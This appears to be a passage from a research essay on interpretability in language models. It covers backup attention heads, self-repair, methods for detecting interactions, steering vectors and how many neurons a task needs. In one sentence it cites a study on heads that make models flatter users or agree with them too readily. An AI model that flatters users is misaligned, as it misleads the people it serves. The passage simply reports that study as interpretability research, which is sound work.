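The best-known backups are in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three heads, called name movers, help write that name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the right name's score exceeds the wrong name's. Removing all three name movers reduced this lead only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads raised their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

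The measured effect of a single head depends heavily on the test. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found that replacing one name mover's output with its output from another prompt lowered the lead by only 0.29, while putting its normal output into a run on that other prompt raised the lead by 2.58. The head would rank 12th in importance by the first test and 1st by the second.

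Groups of heads can even switch from helping to hurting. Replacing the outputs of the 26 heads in the known circuit lowered the lead by 4.75, but replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads add 1.44 to the lead when the circuit works normally but take away about 1.08 when it doesn't, so a single number can't describe their contribution.

A head's label also isn't enough to predict how it interacts with other heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backup heads that behave most like name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were working. Another backup head's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were not working.

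### Too many combinations to test

Twelve parts form 66 pairs and 4,096 subsets, few enough for a researcher to test one by one. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, which form about 524,000 pairs. Its roughly 459,000 MLP neurons form 105 billion pairs and 16 quadrillion triples.

If researchers already know the main parts, they can look for backups with far fewer tests. Gong and colleagues measure each candidate's effect before and after removing the main parts, then rank candidates by how much the effect grows, so the number of tests rises only in proportion to the number of candidates. In GPT-2, this method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure fell to 40% when they instead removed other sets of three heads, causing similar damage, so the method depends on removing the right parts first.

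Other methods search for interactions without a known starting point. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, developed one for the words in a model's input. In "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score each word separately give "never" and "fails" positive scores and miss that the praise comes from the combination. SPEX masks different subsets of the words and records the model's output $f$ for each. For $n$ words there are $2^n$ possible masks, and a sum over all sets of words $S$ describes the outputs exactly:

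$$f(\text{mask}) = \sum_S F(S)\,(-1)^{\text{number of words in } S \text{ left unmasked}}$$

SPEX relies on nearly all the coefficients $F(S)$ being close to zero. It chooses masks using an error-correcting code, which lets a receiver recover a message from a noisy signal. Here the message is the list of sets with large coefficients. For 100 inputs, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model to find interactions among up to five of them, although there are 79 million sets of five or fewer inputs.

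*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold by using another regularity. When a large set of inputs interacted strongly, the sets formed by leaving out one input usually did too. Decision trees learn such nested patterns well, so ProxySPEX trains a collection of small trees to predict the model's output and extracts the coefficients from them.

Butler and colleagues also applied the method to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. They switched off random subsets of the 96 heads in three neighbouring layers and measured the model's accuracy on history questions. When they used the estimated interactions to choose which heads to remove, the model lost less accuracy than when they assumed that effects add up. Interactions accounted for more of the variation in deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer.

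With random masking, even a method that ignores interactions can detect simple backups. In the example where either of two parts is enough, a random mask removes B half the time, and A matters when B is gone, so A's average effect is 5 instead of 0. But if any one of eleven parts is enough, A matters only when the other ten are gone, which happens in one mask out of 1,024. Masks that remove half the heads also damage the model badly, and its parts may interact differently in that state.

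*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ignoring interactions can be good enough for some purposes. With 300 runs, its simpler method found five heads important for mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B about as well as ProxySPEX did with 500. However, ProxySPEX had only a tenth of its original number of runs in this comparison, and finding important heads is easier than predicting what a combination of them will do.

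Later methods improve the estimates further. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) estimates Shapley values, which give each part's average effect over all possible orders of adding the parts. Only interactions among an odd number of parts affect this average, so the method ignores the others and uses a trained proxy to pick out the few that matter. The method in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) benefits more than ProxySPEX from extra trees when it has enough runs to train them. Such proxies save runs by assuming a pattern, and Butler and colleagues found that their trees do worse when the interactions aren't nested.

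### Self-repair

When one part of a network makes up for damage to another, researchers call it self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one attention layer in a seven-billion-parameter model with that layer's output from other prompts. A later attention layer then contributed more to the original answer. This was surprising because the researchers had trained the model without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so might encourage a network to develop backups.

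Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair when they removed single heads on ordinary text. They measured it by taking the amount the head itself adds to the correct token's score, called its direct effect, and subtracting the fall in that score when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

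Some of this repair, perhaps 30%, comes from the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head tends to make the stream shorter, so the division leaves the other contributions larger. Suppose the correct token's score is 10, of which the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head makes the remaining contributions 2% larger. The score becomes $1.02 \times 9.5 = 9.69$, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other part has changed its output.

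Rushing and Nanda thought that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose one in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that the parts that seem to compensate for a removed part were already counteracting it, and that removing it only ends this counteraction.

For example, suppose one neuron adds 10 to an answer's score, and a later neuron always subtracts 40% of what the first one adds, so the score is 6. Removing the first neuron also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by 6 instead of 10, which looks like partial repair. Removing only the later neuron raises the score by 4. Removing both lowers it by 6, so the interaction is $6 - 6 - (-4) = 4$. This is positive, as it would be for a backup, even though no neuron switched on in response to the removal.

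To tell the two apart, Ahmad and colleagues changed the removed signal gradually. A dormant backup should do nothing until the signal becomes weak enough, while a counterweight should respond in proportion. They tested this on true and false statements in four models, where one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the model's verdict. They set the signal of these neurons to different strengths $\lambda$, with 1 for normal, 0 for no signal and $-1$ for the signal of the opposite statement. The contribution of a later direction $r$ was close to a straight line:

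$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 had a negative slope, which makes them counterweights. Lines fitted to three strengths predicted the results at two others with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. The test strengths lay between the fitted ones, so a gentle curve might fit equally well, but a sudden switch would not. The researchers chose directions that write words such as "true" and "false", so the share of counterweights in a whole model could be quite different.

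Counterweights may not explain all self-repair. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates the repair in GPT-2 XL into the release of heads that suppress the answer, the response of all other parts, and normalisation. Removing ten heads produced 0.97 logits of repair, of which the other parts supplied 0.51. When 20 or more heads were removed, the other parts contributed at least twice as much as the release. But this "backup" share covers every part outside the known suppressing heads, so it could include unidentified counterweights.

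Compensation also occurs in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that, in ordinary use, layers correct earlier layers several times on nearly every token. But some behaviours have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the connections that four models used to distinguish living from non-living things, then searched again for others that could take over. It found almost none, although the search could have missed a backup spread over many connections.

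Some studies use "redundancy" for the opposite interaction, where removing parts together does less damage than the sum of removing each alone. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), on why models flatter users or agree with them too readily, describes heads as backups for each other, but finds that removing six of them together did much less damage than their separate effects would suggest. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) also uses the term this way for pairs of SAE latents. In the example where either part is enough, however, removing both does more damage than the sum. We would expect damage below the sum when the parts form a chain, or when the score has little further to fall.

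### Every subset of twelve neurons

The evidence on interactions so far comes mostly from attention heads. Cammarata's essay gives an example with neurons. Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", and removing 18 neurons changes the answer to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers leaves the probability of "Scar" at 0.91.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons such a change needs. Yavuz tested three models with one to two billion parameters on two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone (in this example, one whose answer is "Simba"). This made the model prefer the first-step answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing the activations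 of 12 random neurons never did.

Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. On the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer.

However, the effects of single neurons nearly added up. Their sum, scaled down by about a fifth, explained 84–90% of the variation between subsets, and only 22 of 2,112 pairs showed a clear interaction. Different subsets can each change the answer without any backup, because the answer changes once the combined effect is large enough. Suppose the correct answer leads by 4, and each of the 12 neurons can reduce the lead by 1. Any five neurons are enough to change the answer, and the 12 contain two separate sets of five. If the lead is 7, eight neurons are needed, and any two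 sets of eight must overlap. Consistent with this, Yavuz found separate subsets more often when the model was less sure of its answer, though the dividing line between more and less sure came from inspecting the data.

So these neurons interact less than the heads in GPT-2 do, but the method makes that result more likely. Yavuz selected neurons partly by the effect each had alone, which could exclude neurons that matter only in combination. Yavuz also changed activations only at the last token, and the sample is small.

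Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that the effect of "removing" a neuron depends on what replaces its activation. Setting 12 neurons to zero in a smaller model reduced its lead on questions about capital cities by 27%. Replacing their activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because these neurons had nearly the same activation on every question. The network needed that constant signal, but the neurons didn't seem to carry information about any particular city.

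### One direction at four strengths

Steering a model by adding a vector to its activations raises the same question as removing parts. If directions behave like independent features, doubling a vector should strengthen its effect, and adding two vectors should produce both effects. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, used gradient descent to find steering vectors for which both predictions fail.

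In one experiment, Hewitt found a single direction that steers a language model towards four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, at four different strengths. At each strength, the direction produced the intended behaviour and not the other three. In another experiment, two vectors each steered towards a different task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated third one.

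A few neurons would be enough to produce such behaviour. If $z$ is the strength of a vector, the combination

$$\text{ReLU}(z-1) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(z-2) + \text{ReLU}(z-3)$$

is 1 at $z = 2$ and 0 whenever $z$ is below 1 or above 3. Four such bumps at different strengths could trigger four behaviours. Similarly, a neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(z_1 + z_2 - 1)$ stays silent when either of two vectors is present at strength 1 and activates when both are. In the terms used above, the whole effect is an interaction.

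One objection to steering vectors found by gradient descent is that they are unnatural. An optimiser can search a space of thousands of dimensions for a vector that exploits the model's nonlinearities, much as an attacker searches for an adversarial example. The model may never produce such a vector itself. Hewitt replies that there is no good reason to consider other steering vectors, such as SAE directions and differences between average activations, more natural. Vectors found by gradient descent steer better and preserve the quality of the text, and an average of many activations is also an odd object in a space with so many dimensions. Hewitt invites anyone who thinks the distinction matters to define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes these cases.

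I think the reply is a stronger argument against steering than against features. A researcher who adds a vector can't assume that its effect at one strength holds at another, whichever method produced the vector. But the experiments don't show how the model uses the vectors it produces itself. Ahmad and colleagues found that the response was nearly linear while the signal stayed between its values for a true and a false statement, and levelled off beyond that range. A "natural" change could therefore be defined as one that stays within the range ordinary inputs produce. To test this, researchers could check whether Hewitt's vectors fall in that range at any of their four strengths. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be linear, and argues only that researchers shouldn't rely on it.

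### How many neurons a task needs

Interactions would be easier to handle if only a few parts acted at once. Arora and colleagues counted the neurons that Llama-3.1-8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". They kept a set of neurons $C$ and set all the others to their average activations. With $m$ as the lead of the correct verb form over the wrong one, they measured

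$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\text{no neurons kept})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{no neurons kept})}$$

Arora and colleagues reached nearly perfect faithfulness with about 200 neurons. Setting those neurons to their average values removed nearly all of the model's preference for the correct form.

The number of neurons is small partly because the task measures only the difference between two verb forms, so a neuron that makes verbs in general more likely doesn't count. Effects also nearly add up here. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads on this benchmark both by removal and by restoration, and the two rankings correlated at 0.996. On the task with Mary and John, the correlation was as low as 0.15 in one model. They attribute this gap to how much the compared prompts differ. Changing "parents" to "parent" alters the activations only slightly, and the network behaves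 almost linearly over such a small change.

Answering a two-step question takes a similar number of neurons. For "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons that each accounted for at least 0.5% of the output score. They picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six clusters, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the six clusters altered the answer as their descriptions would suggest. For most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

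### Why the attribution method changes the count

Testing every neuron separately would take hundreds of thousands of runs, so Arora and colleagues estimated importance from gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes. Their first method, integrated gradients, moves a neuron's activation in steps from its value on a contrasting prompt to its actual value and averages the gradient along the way. Circuits of neurons chosen this way had to be somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents. The difference disappeared when they kept the model and task the same but ranked the neurons with RelP, which treats each nonlinearity as multiplication by a fixed number.

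To see how two methods can disagree, suppose an output is $\min(1, a + b)$ and both neurons have activation 1. Either neuron alone produces the full output of 1. If we lower $a$ while $b$ stays at 1, the output doesn't change, so integrated gradients gives each neuron a score of 0. If we instead treat the limit at 1 as multiplication by a fixed number, that number is 1/2, because the activations add up to 2 and the output is 1. Each neuron then gets a score of 1/2. This may not be why RelP did better, but it shows that a method can in principle miss backups.

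*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) found a related failure in networks trained to reverse or sort sequences. Removing a group of early parts did 14 times the damage predicted from removing each part alone. The correlation between gradient scores and measured effects was 0.72 for reversing but only 0.27 for sorting.

Where researchers measure the neurons matters even more. Earlier comparisons used the MLP's output, after the second matrix has mixed the neurons together. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations instead, the circuits were about 100 times smaller. Much of the earlier evidence that neurons need large circuits therefore came from measuring mixtures of neurons rather than individual ones.

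### How many neurons a token needs

Predicting ordinary text takes far more neurons than choosing between "is" and "are". In the test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that raised the loss by only 2.9%, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for each token. They also kept all of the shared expert, which processes every token. inneratom-ai calculates that this keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons, counting the shared expert. Ranking all neurons together instead of layer by layer reduces this to 12% for the same rise in loss, so the ranking rule matters here too.

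inneratom-ai then repeated the test on 23 open models, always allowing the loss to rise by 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, which use every neuron on every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needs is about 20 times as high.

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
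|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers probably overestimate how many neurons matter. The test keeps the strongest activations, which aren't always the ones with the largest effect on the output. It also sets the others to zero, so it has to keep neurons that only supply a constant signal, like those in Yavuz's experiment. The 2.9% limit may also be stricter for large models. Their loss is usually lower to begin with, so the same percentage allows a smaller absolute rise.

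Even if the true numbers were ten times smaller, the largest Gemma model would still use tens of thousands of neurons on each token, and a researcher who understood every one would have to work out how they combine. The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of neurons. The 14,000 neurons that the smallest Gemma model uses on each token form about 98 million pairs, and the 286,000 that the largest uses form about 41 billion.

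Small circuits have a milder version of this problem. Arora and colleagues traced the connections among the 1,000 neurons most important for verb agreement, and needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness. They say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and recommend clustering the neurons.

Clustering would help most if neurons interacted strongly within a cluster and only weakly with neurons outside it, because researchers could then study each cluster separately. Testing this would require measuring interactions among far more parts than these experiments did. Yavuz tested 12 neurons at a time, and Butler and colleagues tested 96 heads.
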